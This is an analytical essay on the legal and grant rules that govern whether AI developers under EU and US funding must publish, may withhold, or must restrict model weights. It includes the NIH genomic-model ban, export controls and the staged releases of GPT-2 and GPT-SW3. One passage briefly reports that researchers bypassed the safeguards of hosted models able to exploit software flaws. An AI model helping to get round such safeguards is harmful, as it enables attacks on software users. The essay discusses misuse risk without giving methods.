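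The call does not name weights, but it clearly covers them, because the Commission asks for everything scientists need to reuse a trained model, and they can't adapt one without its weights. The exception at the end could apply to the whole sentence or only to the training data and other extras. This makes little difference for weights, because they belong either to the model itself or to the extras, and on the natural reading the exception applies to both.

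Applicants should also assess how people could misuse the model. For example, a materials model might suggest toxic compounds, and an agricultural one might help someone choose a plant disease to spread. The Commission does not explicitly link this assessment to the exception, but a serious risk of misuse is an obvious justification for withholding weights. A cautious team therefore has more freedom under this call than under the 2024 Digital Europe call, which included a request for safety tests but no way to act on a bad result.

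The main weakness is timing, because applicants must assess the risks and include a plan for making the model public in their proposal, before they have trained anything. If they promise full release and later find a dangerous ability, they will have to reopen a question that the proposal seemed to settle. They can avoid this by making the plan depend on later tests. They should also explain how scientists would use the model if the weights stayed closed, because Ideal-ist lists support for research communities with limited access to modern AI tools among the expected outcomes. A hosted version would give these communities at least part of the benefit.

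A more recent Digital Europe call has a stricter openness rule, but its scope is less clear. The European Commission's *AI Continent* (2026) offers €8.5 million for three or four projects that automate the reports companies send to regulators. Applicants are to use machine learning for monitoring and reporting, and they "must ensure that the systems developed are open source", but the topic never mentions weights. A project could publish the program code, withhold the trained model and claim that the system was open source, though a critic would reply that the code cannot do the monitoring and reporting without the model.

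Both have a point, since definitions of open-source AI differ and the Commission did not say which parts of a system it wanted opened. The projects may also handle company accounts and individual transactions, and a model trained on them could reveal some of that data. The Commission insists on confidentiality in the same topic, so a project that trained on real company records would have a strong case for withholding the weights or releasing a separate model trained on artificial records.

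### How scoring turns promises into duties

Competition for funding puts pressure on applicants to release weights even when a call doesn't require it. Openness could count for more in the 2024 Digital Europe call than it usually does in Horizon Europe, where it is one item among many. The European Commission told evaluators to score how well a proposal matched its topic's objectives and how far it would achieve the expected outcomes and deliverables. A proposal to withhold the weights of the open foundation model would have lost marks on both criteria.

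Applicants for that topic could express reservations about safety, but they had to show that companies would get a model they could fine-tune. Evaluators also scored plans for dissemination, so an applicant who seemed unsure about release risked looking less ambitious than a rival who promised to release everything. There was only enough money for one full-size grant, so even a small loss of marks could be decisive.

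A promise made in a grant proposal can become binding once the proposal is funded. Suppose a Horizon Europe team faces only the usual recommendation to open its model, but lists "public release of all weights" as a deliverable for month 30 to impress the evaluators. If the Commission accepts the proposal, the deliverable goes into the grant agreement, and the team has a firm duty that neither the programme nor the call imposed. A more careful applicant would promise to decide on release by that month and to provide the test results behind the decision. This is less impressive, but the team can keep the promise whatever the tests show.

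Applicants for computing time face much less pressure to publish weights. On its science track, EuroHPC JU scores proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan, then allocates time to successful applicants in the order they applied. Its 2024 rules worked similarly, with the same minimum marks as Horizon Europe. A promise to publish weights might help a borderline proposal pass, but one that would pass anyway gains nothing from a higher score, so the applicant has no reason to promise more openness than it wants.

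### A duty that arrives later

The public-emergency clause is different because a team signing the grant agreement does not know whether it will ever have to act on the clause. Under Horizon Europe's version, the duty begins when the funder makes a request, so the team does not have to judge for itself whether an emergency has begun. After the request, the team must open the model immediately or, if it has a legitimate interest in keeping the model closed, license it.

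The European Commission has also used the clause outside research grants. Its 2024 Digital Europe call applied "access to results in case of a public emergency" to all four topics. The same list of clauses limits how projects may transfer and license their results. If the developers of the open foundation model received an emergency request, licensing the model to particular organisations would therefore fit these terms better than a public download, especially as the Commission had already planned to license it only to European actors.

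The word "immediately" leaves little time for thorough safety tests. A team that starts them when the request arrives may have to answer before it has results. It could claim a legitimate interest in keeping the model closed, but it would have little evidence for this. A team whose model might be useful in a crisis should test it for dangerous uses as soon as it is trained. It should also work out in advance which hospitals or laboratories could receive the weights under licence and keep them secure.

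## Grounds on which a developer may keep weights back

Under the standard Horizon Europe grant agreement, a team that has publicly described its model can usually keep the weights private without giving a reason. It needs a reason if a stricter duty applies, for example because its funding call requires open weights or because a reader wants to check a paper. The agreement contains several grounds for an exception, but none explicitly covers the risk that others will misuse a result, so a developer worried about misuse has to rely on a ground that the Commission wrote for another purpose.

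The available grounds depend on the duty.

| Duty | Grounds for an exception |
|---|---|
| Disseminate results | Protection of intellectual property, security rules, legitimate interests |
| Open research data | The recipient's legitimate interests, or "any other constraints", such as EU competitive interests and the recipient's other obligations under the agreement |
| Give access for checking a paper | Legitimate interests or constraints |
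| Open research outputs in a public emergency | Legitimate interests, but the recipient must then license the output |
| Extra dissemination or open-science duties set by a call | None, unless the call itself provides one |

The last row is unfavourable to a developer who wants to keep weights back, because firm duties to publish weights usually come from calls for proposals. In Annex 5, the European Commission requires recipients to comply with these additional duties and adds no reservation. It did add reservations to the clauses on validation and emergencies, so the omission is probably deliberate.

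### What each ground was written for

The intellectual property ground mainly protects patents and trade secrets. The European Commission warns in its annotated agreement that telling even one outsider who has no duty of secrecy about an invention can ruin a later patent application. A company that plans to sell a model can use this ground to keep the weights as a trade secret. A university that has no such plan and worries only about misuse would be giving a false reason if it cited intellectual property.

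Security rules are a much more relevant ground for withholding weights. The Commission's examples of security issues include information on weaknesses in critical infrastructure and tools for detecting organised crime. After a security review, the funder can attach a recommendation that limits who may see a result, and the team then needs written approval to share it more widely. A model that finds flaws in power-station software would be a clear candidate for such a limit. A developer's own concerns, however sensible, are not enough, because the restriction has to come from someone with the authority to impose it.

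"Any other constraints" is a broader phrase. The European Commission gives data protection, confidentiality, trade secrets and security rules as examples, but does not limit the phrase to them. Most of these are laws or agreements that already bind the team, so danger alone would be a new kind of constraint. The phrase also appears only in the clauses on research data and on access for checking papers. In a dispute over a paper, it would more naturally lead to supervised access than to outright refusal.

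The recipient's other obligations under the agreement are the most promising ground. If publishing a result would breach one of them, the recipient must keep the result closed. The table lists this ground under research data, but the Commission's annotations apply the same principle to all dissemination, with personal data and security as examples. A developer who fears misuse should therefore look for a duty that the release would breach, and is most likely to find one in the ethics rules.

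### Is public safety a legitimate interest?

The agreement does not define "legitimate interests". A developer could argue that the term covers public safety as follows:

1. Legitimate interests are not limited to commercial ones.
2. A developer has an interest of its own in preventing serious misuse of its model.
3. That interest is legitimate.
4. Publishing the weights would harm it, and a milder restriction would not be enough to protect it.

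The European Commission's wording supports the claim that non-commercial interests count as legitimate. The data clause refers to legitimate interests "including regarding commercial exploitation", which makes commerce one example. The clause on protecting results separately lists commercial prospects, the partners' legitimate interests and "any other legitimate interests". The last phrase would add little if only commercial interests qualified.

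It is harder to show that the interest is the developer's own. The data clause protects "the beneficiary's legitimate interests", and public safety is everyone's interest. The dissemination clause, which does cover weights, doesn't specify whose interests it protects, so on the wording alone they could be anyone's. However, in its annotations the European Commission paraphrases this clause as protecting "their legitimate interests", meaning the recipients'. Its examples of harm to partners involve trade secrets and difficulties in protecting results. When discussing research integrity, it describes recipients' legitimate interests as "regarding IPRs [intellectual property rights] and data sharing".

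A developer can answer that misuse would harm it too. The funder accepts no liability for damage that a project causes to third parties, so if criminals used the model, the developer would have to deal with any lawsuits and the damage to its reputation. Avoiding that harm is a private interest in the ordinary sense. Oddly, this argument would give a famous company a better ground for withholding a model than an unknown laboratory with an equally dangerous one. A public university could avoid this oddity by arguing that its purpose is to serve the public, so public safety is its own interest.

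The legitimacy of the interest is easier to defend. The ethics rules in Annex 5 require recipients to pay particular attention to protecting human health and people's physical integrity, and to take responsibility for the "wider impacts" of their research. An interest in carrying out these duties can hardly be illegitimate, since the same contract imposes them. The integrity rules also favour openness, but only "where possible".

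The claim about harm depends on evidence, and so would the outcome of many disputes, probably. A team that has fine-tuned a mediocre model and is uneasy about misuse in general has a poor case, since anyone can download a better model. The case is strong if tests show that the model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, and does so better than any model already available, but the team would still have to explain why gated access or a delay would not be enough.

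The emergency clause, whose only exception is for legitimate interests, offers some further support for counting safety as one. If safety could never count, the Commission could ask a team to publish a dangerous virus model, and the clause would give the team no way to object. It is hard to believe that the drafters wanted this.

A specific, well-documented danger therefore probably qualifies, at least when the developer presents it as a threat to its own interests, but a vague worry probably doesn't. The EU's General Court would decide any dispute between the developer and the Commission, subject to appeal. A developer that can secure a firmer ground should do so before relying on this one.

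### Ethics and security review

Applicants can obtain a firmer ground for keeping weights back through the review of their proposal. According to *Potential misuse of research* (2024), a guidance note for applicants, those whose research raises concerns about misuse must declare this in the form's security issues table, ethics issues table or both. They must also explain the risks, how they will prevent or reduce them, and which laws cover materials, methods or knowledge that could do harm "if they were released, modified or enhanced". This wording fits model weights well, because once a developer releases them, strangers can modify the model by fine-tuning it.

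The guidance note cannot add an exception to the grant agreement, but what applicants write in response can become part of their contract. Applicants use the European Commission's *Security issues information* (2022), a form for the security section of a proposal, to describe how their results could be misused. The section then becomes a binding part of Annex 1, which describes the project. A team that wants to make release depend on safety tests can therefore include that condition in the section and specify which dangers the tests must cover. The section does not count towards the proposal's page limit, so applicants have room to be specific.

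Only some proposals get a thorough security check. Applicants answer a security questionnaire, and their proposals may then be scrutinised, according to *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, a page from HaDEA, one of the agencies that manage EU grants. The Commission can also flag a whole topic as sensitive in advance. Reviewers look mainly for results that could help criminals or terrorists. A general language model can also help them, but a proposal about translation or customer service may not look like a security project.

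Ethics review has a wider scope. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) states that how people deploy or use an AI system "may change the ethical characteristics of the system". Publishing the weights is about as large a change in deployment as a developer can make.

An ethics panel can attach binding requirements to a project. It could, for example, require misuse tests before any release of weights. The tests would then be one of the recipient's obligations under the agreement, so a team that withheld a model after a bad result would no longer need to argue about legitimate interests. Without such a requirement, the team can still cite general principles, such as the European Commission's "minimising harm and maximising benefit", but a critic could reply that withholding a useful model reduces the benefit.

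Both reviews normally take place before the grant begins, so reviewers know only what the applicants tell them. If applicants play down the risk of misuse to get through review quickly and later refuse to publish because of that same risk, the Commission can cite their own form against them. This objection does not apply in the same way to a dangerous ability that nobody expected. The panels can also add requirements after checks during the project.

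The rule that Horizon Europe projects must focus on civil applications doesn't allow a developer to refuse to publish a model merely because an army might download it. The Commission allows research with possible military uses as long as the project's focus is civil, and since June 2026 the agreement has allowed calls to depart from the rule altogether.

### How to withhold weights correctly

The duty to justify closed data does not extend to weights, but teams should still record why they are withholding them, either in the data management plan or in the plan for exploiting and disseminating results, which most projects must submit and update. A useful entry would describe the tests and their results, list who can still get access, and give a date for reconsidering the decision. The Commission encourages teams to make data management plans public unless there are reasons not to, but a team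 should leave the details of a dangerous ability out of the public version because thieves could use them to choose which model to steal.

A team has to send its partners the 15-day notice only before publication, so it does not need to send one to withhold its own weights. A partner that wants to stop another's release must show that the release would significantly harm its own interests "in relation to the results or background". A hospital, for example, could object if the weights might reveal its patients' records. A university that objects only because it considers the release reckless has a weaker case, because the harm would fall on the public.

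The period for objecting is also short. The European Commission counts calendar days, so the period for a notice sent just before Christmas could end in early January, before anyone has tested the model. Partners may agree on different terms. A consortium that expects to train a capable model should agree at the start on a longer period and make serious misuse an explicit reason for objecting.

If withholding the weights might conflict with a promise to the funder, the team must immediately tell both the Commission and its partners, because the agreement requires recipients to report circumstances that affect compliance or could delay the project. A team that finds a serious hazard should therefore not wait for the next periodic report, even if it hopes to fix the problem.

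A team that has promised public weights as a deliverable has to request an amendment to keep them back. The project's coordinator submits the request with reasons and supporting documents, and the Commission has 45 days to accept or refuse. If it doesn't reply in that time, the request counts as rejected under the agreement. The Commission can't accept a change that would call into question its decision to award the grant or be unfair to other applicants. Replacing public weights with gated access should be easier to approve than withholding everything, because outsiders still get much of what the project promised.

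Teams also need to be careful when handing over a model, because the funder has a permanent right to use materials it receives from recipients, including deliverables, for communication and dissemination, including by posting them online as downloadable files. An official is unlikely to publish dangerous weights on purpose, but a team should still either identify the file as sensitive in writing before sending it, which obliges both sides to keep it confidential, or offer the Commission a supervised demonstration instead of the file.

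### What happens if the reason isn't good enough

A team that ignores a recommendation to publish its weights does not breach the agreement. If it breaks a binding duty without a valid ground, the Commission can choose from several measures, and the table lists the main ones.

| Measure | When the Commission can use it | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a payment deadline | A report is missing or incomplete, or the amount due is in doubt | The team waits longer for that payment |
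| Suspending payments | It finds or suspects a serious breach | Work continues, and its costs normally remain eligible |
| Suspending the grant | It finds or suspects a serious breach | The EU does not cover work done during the suspension |
| Reducing the grant | It finds a serious breach | The team receives less, or repays part of the money |
| Ending the grant or one partner's participation | It finds a serious breach | Funding stops, but duties on dissemination continue |

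The Commission must explain its reasons and give recipients 30 days to respond, except when it suspends a single payment deadline. It can also exclude an organisation from future EU funding or impose financial penalties under separate rules. A university that depends on EU grants might fear exclusion more than the loss of one payment.

The Commission calculates reductions separately for each partner, in proportion to the seriousness and duration of the breach. Suppose a university's accepted share of the grant is €1 million and it has already received €900,000. If the Commission reduced its share by 20%, the university would be entitled to €800,000 and have to repay €100,000. The agreement sets no reduction rate for withheld weights.

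According to the European Commission, the most frequent breach is doing work that does not match the description in Annex 1. A team that promised public weights and delivered only a paper could commit this breach. The Commission's examples of penalties involve other misconduct, such as false declarations in a proposal and xenophobic statements by a campaign group. None concerns an AI model, so developers can learn little from them about how severely the Commission would treat a developer that withheld weights in good faith.

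Most of these measures are financial. The funder does not own the results, and the agreement has no procedure for seizing and publishing a model.

### A call requires open weights and the model fails a test

Suppose a Horizon Europe call requires the winner to publish its weights, without exception. Two months before the deadline, testers find that the model gives people without laboratory training real help in growing a dangerous virus. Further training reduces this help, but the testers can restore the ability by fine-tuning.

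The team can't cite its legitimate interests, because that reservation doesn't apply to extra duties set by a funding call. It also can't claim force majeure, the contract's term for unforeseeable events that prevent someone from fulfilling a duty. The team can still upload the file, and it can hardly call the danger unforeseeable after testing for it.

The ethics rules give the team a better argument. Under the European Commission's order of precedence, Annex 5 ranks above the main terms of the agreement, which rank above Annex 1. If the release were only a deliverable the team promised in Annex 1, the ethics duties in Annex 5 would prevail over it. A release required by the call is harder to override, because Annex 5 also obliges recipients to follow such requirements. The team's duty to publish would then conflict with its duty to protect human health, both would have equal rank, and a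 court might have to decide between them.

To avoid this dispute, the team should report the test result at once, ask for an ethics or security review, and propose an amendment that gives vetted researchers access to the weights and everyone else a hosted version. If the Commission needs more time, the partners can ask it to suspend all or part of the grant, but they would have to show that exceptional circumstances made the work impossible or excessively difficult. They would have to pay for any work during the suspension from their own funds.

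If the Commission refused everything, the team should still keep the weights private and challenge any penalty, because a court can order the Commission to return money it wrongly withheld, but nobody can recall released weights. This reasoning holds only for a danger as serious and well documented as this one. A developer that used it whenever a test produced an awkward result would make the call's requirement worthless.

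### A company cites safety to protect its product

Suppose the university in a consortium wants to publish a language model it trained with a software company's help. The company objects on the fourteenth day. It says criminals could use the model to write convincing fraudulent emails, but it also plans to sell the model.

The company may not need the safety argument, because commercial exploitation is also a recognised interest. If the weights would reveal its trade secrets, it can ask for safeguards, but it has to show significant harm. In its guidance on the related rules for protecting and transferring results, the European Commission says that a benefit to a competitor is not by itself a sufficient reason to object. The Commission would probably take a similar view here, so a company with a weak commercial case might be tempted to cite the risk of criminal misuse instead.

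The university should ask for evidence that the model makes fraud easier than existing downloadable models do. The company would probably struggle to show this for ordinary fraudulent emails. If the company also refuses to let independent researchers test the model in confidence, or wants to withhold the weights only until its product has been on sale for a year, its concern is probably commercial.

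A company that plans to sell a product may still be sincere about its reasons for keeping the weights back, because it can sell a hosted service and still control how customers use the model.

A company that wants to keep weights back for both safety and commercial reasons should state both. The Commission treats submitting false information as a serious breach, so a company that invents a safety concern could lose part of its grant, while an honest commercial objection would at worst be rejected.

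## When the funder itself forbids or limits release

A developer that must withhold model weights can't publish them unless the funder or another authority lifts the ban, whereas one that is only permitted to withhold them can change its mind. The banned developer doesn't have to show that release would be dangerous, and it usually gains nothing by showing that it would be harmless.

Bans are also harder to enforce than duties to publish. If a team misses a deadline for publishing weights, the funder can still press it to publish them, but if a team publishes weights in breach of a ban, cutting its grant won't get them back. A ban therefore works only if the team knows about it before uploading the weights.

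### Models trained on protected genomes

NIH imposes the clearest ban. Researchers must apply for human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories, and NIH approves particular users for a particular project. These users agree not to share the data, or any "Data Derivatives", with anyone outside their application without NIH's written approval. They also agree to destroy the material when the project closes.

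NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classifies generative models trained on human genomic data as derivatives, "including model parameters" (weights). Approved users may continue training models if NIH has approved that use. But they may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. To continue using the model, they can ask NIH to renew an expiring project.

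Under Horizon Europe, the argument that weights are processed training data favours openness. NIH used a similar idea to restrict sharing. Its version is easier to defend, because recovering even one participant's genome from the weights would breach privacy, even if the rest of the training set could not be recovered.

NIH explained this concern two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Generative models may memorise some of their training data and later leak it. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a certain person's record was in the training set, which can reveal a diagnosis if the data came from a study that recruited only people with a rare disease. A genome also carries information about relatives and, unlike a password, cannot be changed after a leak.

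The evidence NIH cited was mostly indirect. Of the five studies it listed, three were about language models and two about privacy techniques in medicine. Genomic models may leak more or less data than the models in those studies. Still, the participants gave their data on the understanding that NIH would control access, so a temporary ban was a reasonable precaution.

The duty to delete models harms science more than the limit on sharing does. The limit prevents a journal reviewer without NIH approval from examining the weights, but deletion prevents anyone from examining them after the project closes. If the team has published its code, other approved users could train the model again, but they would have to pay for the computing and would probably not get identical weights.

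NIH also left the scope of the ban unclear by not defining "generative" in the notice. A model that only estimates a person's risk of diabetes isn't generative in the ordinary sense, but it may leak training data too. The general rule against sharing derivatives could still cover it.

### A pause with no end date

In its May 2025 request, NIH called the ban a temporary pause. It asked for comments by 16 July on how serious the risk of leaks was and which techniques could reduce it, and it promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share their models.

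The next major document, a general policy on controlled-access data that NIH (2025) proposed in December, did not contain that guidance or address AI models. It listed the types of human data that researchers would have to protect, including genomes, proteins, health records and images of the face or head. Researchers could share such data openly if participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. A repository that only asked its users to register would not count as controlled-access.

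If NIH adopted this list and treated models trained on any of the listed data as derivatives, models trained on brain scans or hospital records could face the same ban as genomic ones. NIH hasn't proposed this, but a team that plans to publish such a model would be wise to ask participants at the start for consent to open release.

One part of the draft suggests an alternative to releasing a model. Laboratories often measure only some positions in a genome and use an "imputation server" to fill in the rest by comparison with a reference panel, which the operator may have built from controlled data. Users upload partial genomes and get completed ones back without seeing the panel. NIH asked whether to let approved users run such servers, as long as the users protect the servers against attacks and a federal agency funds or operates them. A generative model could be hosted on similar terms.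 Hosting would not remove the risk of leaking training data, and one of the studies NIH cited is about extracting such data from language models already in commercial use. But the operator could limit queries or shut the service down.

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 replies to the draft. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that scientists with fewer resources could not easily meet the proposed security standard and would in effect be unable to share data. *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (Randolph, 2026) reports that a federation of biology societies had similar worries about paperwork and repository capacity.

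The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. Approved outsiders could then check a model without downloading it, but NIH would first have to relax the requirement to delete models so that they remain available to check.

By early December 2026, NIH appeared to have issued neither a final policy nor the promised guidance on AI. The March 2025 notice therefore seems to remain in force, and the temporary pause has lasted 20 months.

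### Secrecy in EU grants

In Horizon Europe, a security recommendation can restrict release before a team has trained a model. The European Commission's model grant agreement sets no deadline for the funder to give or refuse written approval, so a team that hopes to publish should ask early.

Suppose a project trains a model on sensitive police records about smuggling routes. The recommendation might cover the records without mentioning the model, even though the model could reveal some of their contents. The agreement has no equivalent of NIH's statement that a model is a derivative of its training data, so the team should ask the Commission to specify in the recommendation whether it covers the model.

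The rules for classified information are stricter. A security classification guide in the project description sets out how to treat it, and the restrictions last until someone with the authority declassifies it. Team members may not disclose it, even to other participants, without explicit written approval. They also need approval to subcontract work that involves classified information, and the subcontractors must be from the EU or from a country that has a suitable security agreement with the EU. Weights that are classified cannot be released openly.

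### A European licence for a worldwide file

For some Horizon Europe calls, the Commission restricts who can take part and who can control the participants, to protect the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The winners may not transfer or license their results to organisations in ineligible countries without prior approval. The limit can also cover organisations based in an eligible country but controlled from an ineligible one, such as the French subsidiary of an American firm.

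An open licence gives everyone the same rights. If a consortium releases its weights under one, and a company in an ineligible country downloads them, the consortium has licensed a result to that company without approval. It can't easily get approval beforehand, because its request must describe the licensee and the planned use in detail, and it doesn't know who will download the file. The Commission could perhaps approve an open release as a whole, but the procedure is designed for identifiable licensees.

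The consortium could instead license the weights only to eligible organisations and check who owns each applicant. The weights would then be gated, as in the EU's €25 million call for a European language model. The consortium could also host the model, so that users would receive its answers but no right to the weights.

The clause also has a gap, because it covers ownership and licences but not access to files. A team could put the weights on a public website with a licence valid only for eligible organisations and argue that it had complied. People elsewhere could still download the weights, though they would have no legal right to use them. The Commission would surely object, and a funder that wants to prevent this should restrict access to the weights explicitly.

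Under other Horizon Europe calls, the Commission has a weaker power to object to exclusive licences for organisations outside the EU and the countries associated with the programme. An open licence is not exclusive, so the Commission can't use this power to block the release of open weights. In Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, the same power also covers non-exclusive licences. If a Euratom call includes this power, a team would have to notify the funder before an open release and wait up to 60 days for its decision.

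Calls that restrict control for strategic reasons can also limit what a team builds on. Unless the funder agrees otherwise, the results must be free from control or restrictions by an ineligible country or an entity from one. A consortium that fine-tuned an American model could break this rule if the original licence let the American company restrict the new version.

### When a call allows military uses

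*Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) created a "targeted exception" to Horizon Europe's civil-only rule. The European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which supports start-ups and other small companies, can now fund dual-use (civil and military) projects. A related investment scheme can also support critical defence technologies.

In June 2026, the Commission added "unless provided otherwise in the call conditions" to the civil-only clause of the model grant agreement. The European Innovation Council also amended its work programme that month, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU research and innovation funding expands to defence and dual-use technologies* (2026).

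According to *Dual-use and defence technologies*, a guide to the new funding, the council considers a technology dual-use only if it has a credible commercial case in both civilian and defence markets. A translation model that soldiers could use would not qualify on that basis alone. Companies that qualify can receive Accelerator grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €10 million.

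The change may lead to a ban on publishing weights, though it does not itself impose one. Lawmakers allowed the Commission to limit dual-use calls to organisations from the EU, with or without certain associated countries, and to exclude companies under foreign control. If the Commission uses this option in a call to protect strategic interests, the licensing limits apply, and a worldwide open licence needs approval. Applicants who plan to release weights should therefore check the eligibility conditions as well as the section on dissemination. The rules for purely civilian projects stay the same.

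Lawmakers also opened all parts of the Digital Europe Programme to projects with dual-use potential and allowed limits on who can participate. This may affect more AI developers, since the €25 million language-model call came from this programme.

### American research stays open unless classified

In the United States, the starting point is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should classify such research if national security requires controlling it. Otherwise, the government should not restrict publication unless a statute provides for the restriction.

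A university group that trains a model to publish its findings fits this definition well. A company that uses federal money to develop a product may not, because the directive distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development and proprietary work. The directive limits only what the government may forbid, so a university that considers its own model dangerous can still keep the weights private. The directive is presidential policy rather than a statute, so a president could replace it.

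NIH's ban on sharing models is based on the privacy of research participants and on an agreement that researchers accept to get the data. The directive is about national security, so the ban does not necessarily breach this principle, even though nobody has classified the models. This distinction is less clear in the draft policy of December 2025, which NIH justified partly by national security. The policy would require repositories to restrict sharing with "countries of concern", including China.

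US export rules exempt fundamental research only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A university that signs an agreement letting a sponsor veto the release of a model could lose this exemption. It might then need an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreign colleague, even on its own campus.

### Export controls and published weights

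Export controls apply regardless of who paid for a model. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most American export controls on civilian technology, tried to extend them to model weights. The rule covered only certain advanced models with closed weights. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that "published" technology falls outside BIS's regulations. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

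BIS also had a policy reason for not controlling open weights. It judged that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster's briefing on a new rule that mainly restricts access to advanced chips.

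The US government has used export law to prevent misuse of AI models at least once, though the models were hosted. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks after the order, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

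The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised three times that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A customer has sued to overturn the order. If the order stands, the government will have more power over a model whose maker can block users than over published weights, which nobody can control.

The US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models has the same gap, since it reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right, because the last chance to act on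 a review's findings is before the weights are released. A licensing system would face a further obstacle, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also exempts basic scientific research and technology and software in the public domain. Its control list has no general entry for AI model weights, although a model specially designed for a listed use, such as making certain weapons, could still be controlled. In both the EU and the United States, the exemption for published material requires that recipients be free to pass it on. Gated weights usually don't meet this condition, so a gated release can face more export rules than a public one. This matters little for most models now, because neither the EU nor the United States specifically controls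 weights.

It is less clear whether the European exemption covers publishing something for the first time. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence and published the paper. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. A developer whose model contains controlled knowledge about pathogens could face the same requirement.

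### Whom the bans protect

Most of these limits protect either the people in the training data or a government's control over technology.

| Limit | Main purpose | Who may receive the weights |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's ban on sharing genomic models | Privacy of research participants | Collaborators who are approved users, until the project closes |
| EU security recommendation | Preventing the harm found in the security review | People inside the limits of the recommendation, and others with written approval |
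| EU classification | Security of the EU and its members | People with authorisation |
| EU strategic-interest limit | European control of technology | Eligible organisations, and others with approval |

The security recommendation is the most likely to prevent misuse by the public, provided applicants disclose the risk. A strategic-interest limit does little to prevent misuse within Europe.

The NIH ban is even less suited to preventing misuse, because it depends on where the training data came from, not on what the model can do. A team that trains a generative model on controlled human genomes to study heart disease has to delete it when the project closes, even if the only harm anyone could do with it is to breach privacy. Another team might train a model on public virus genomes and find that it can design more contagious strains. The NIH notice doesn't apply to that model, so unless another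 rule forbids release, the team decides whether to publish the weights.

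## Staged and gated release under a grant

If no ban applies, a developer can open a model gradually instead of all at once.

Staged release means widening access in steps, with a check before each step. The steps can go from smaller models to larger ones, or from few users to many. Without the checks, the steps only delay the release. Gated access means giving the weights only to people who apply, identify themselves or accept terms. A developer can stage a release without a gate, by publishing the smallest model for everyone first. It can also keep a gate with no plan to widen access, which is one way to use a controlled licence like that of the Dutch model GPT-NL.

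OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release, later placed release options on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with gradual release as one of the levels in between.

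### How Sweden released GPT-SW3

A Swedish project combined staged and gated release. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, developed the language model GPT-SW3 with the research institute RISE and the research programme WASP. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) describes models of six sizes, from 126 million to 40 billion parameters, trained on Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English texts and some program code. The team trained the small models first to catch mistakes using less computing power, and found that a script had failed to mark where documents ended. They staged the release by type of user, not by model size.

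The public first used GPT-SW3 through hosted access. From October 2022 to January 2023, visitors to a Nobel Prize Museum exhibition in Stockholm had more than 7,000 conversations with Klara, a chatbot that ran on the model.

On 23 January 2023 AI Sweden invited applications for the weights. In *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, Gillblad (2023) warned that people could use the models to write hateful or misleading text, and that the models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training texts. But Gillblad thought that developers could learn to reduce these problems only by trying the models on real tasks. AI Sweden therefore began with users who promised to avoid harmful uses and to share what they learned. Every applicant needed manual approval, according to WASP (2023).

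Under AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license*, applicants had to belong to a Nordic company, university or public body, describe their intended use, and agree to give feedback. Individuals also had to point to recent work, such as an article or code. AI Sweden could still admit someone who failed a condition. Approved users could pass the model on if they reported the new recipients and applied the same access policy to them. Applicants did not have to explain how they would protect the model file from theft, even though the policy was partly meant to keep out hostile users.

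AI Sweden ended gated access to the GPT-SW3 models on 16 November 2023, nearly ten months later. Sahlgren (2023) wrote in *Open release of GPT-SW3* that users' feedback had made an open release "the natural next step". Anyone could now download and modify the models and build commercial products on them. Sahlgren expected this to speed up the use of AI in the Nordic region.

### What the feedback could show

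Feedback from approved users is good evidence about ordinary use. A public agency that tries to summarise documents will soon notice if the model writes clumsy Swedish or invents facts, and a small company will find out whether it can run the model at all. But the feedback is poor evidence about misuse, because AI Sweden had selected people who promised not to misuse the model. Other people might use it to generate propaganda even if none of the approved users did.

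AI Sweden did not publish the feedback with its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how many users replied or whether any reported a serious problem. The test scores that Ekgren and colleagues published can't replace that feedback, because they measure reasoning and knowledge rather than how much the models would help someone do harm. The tests were in English because the team lacked suitable Swedish ones.

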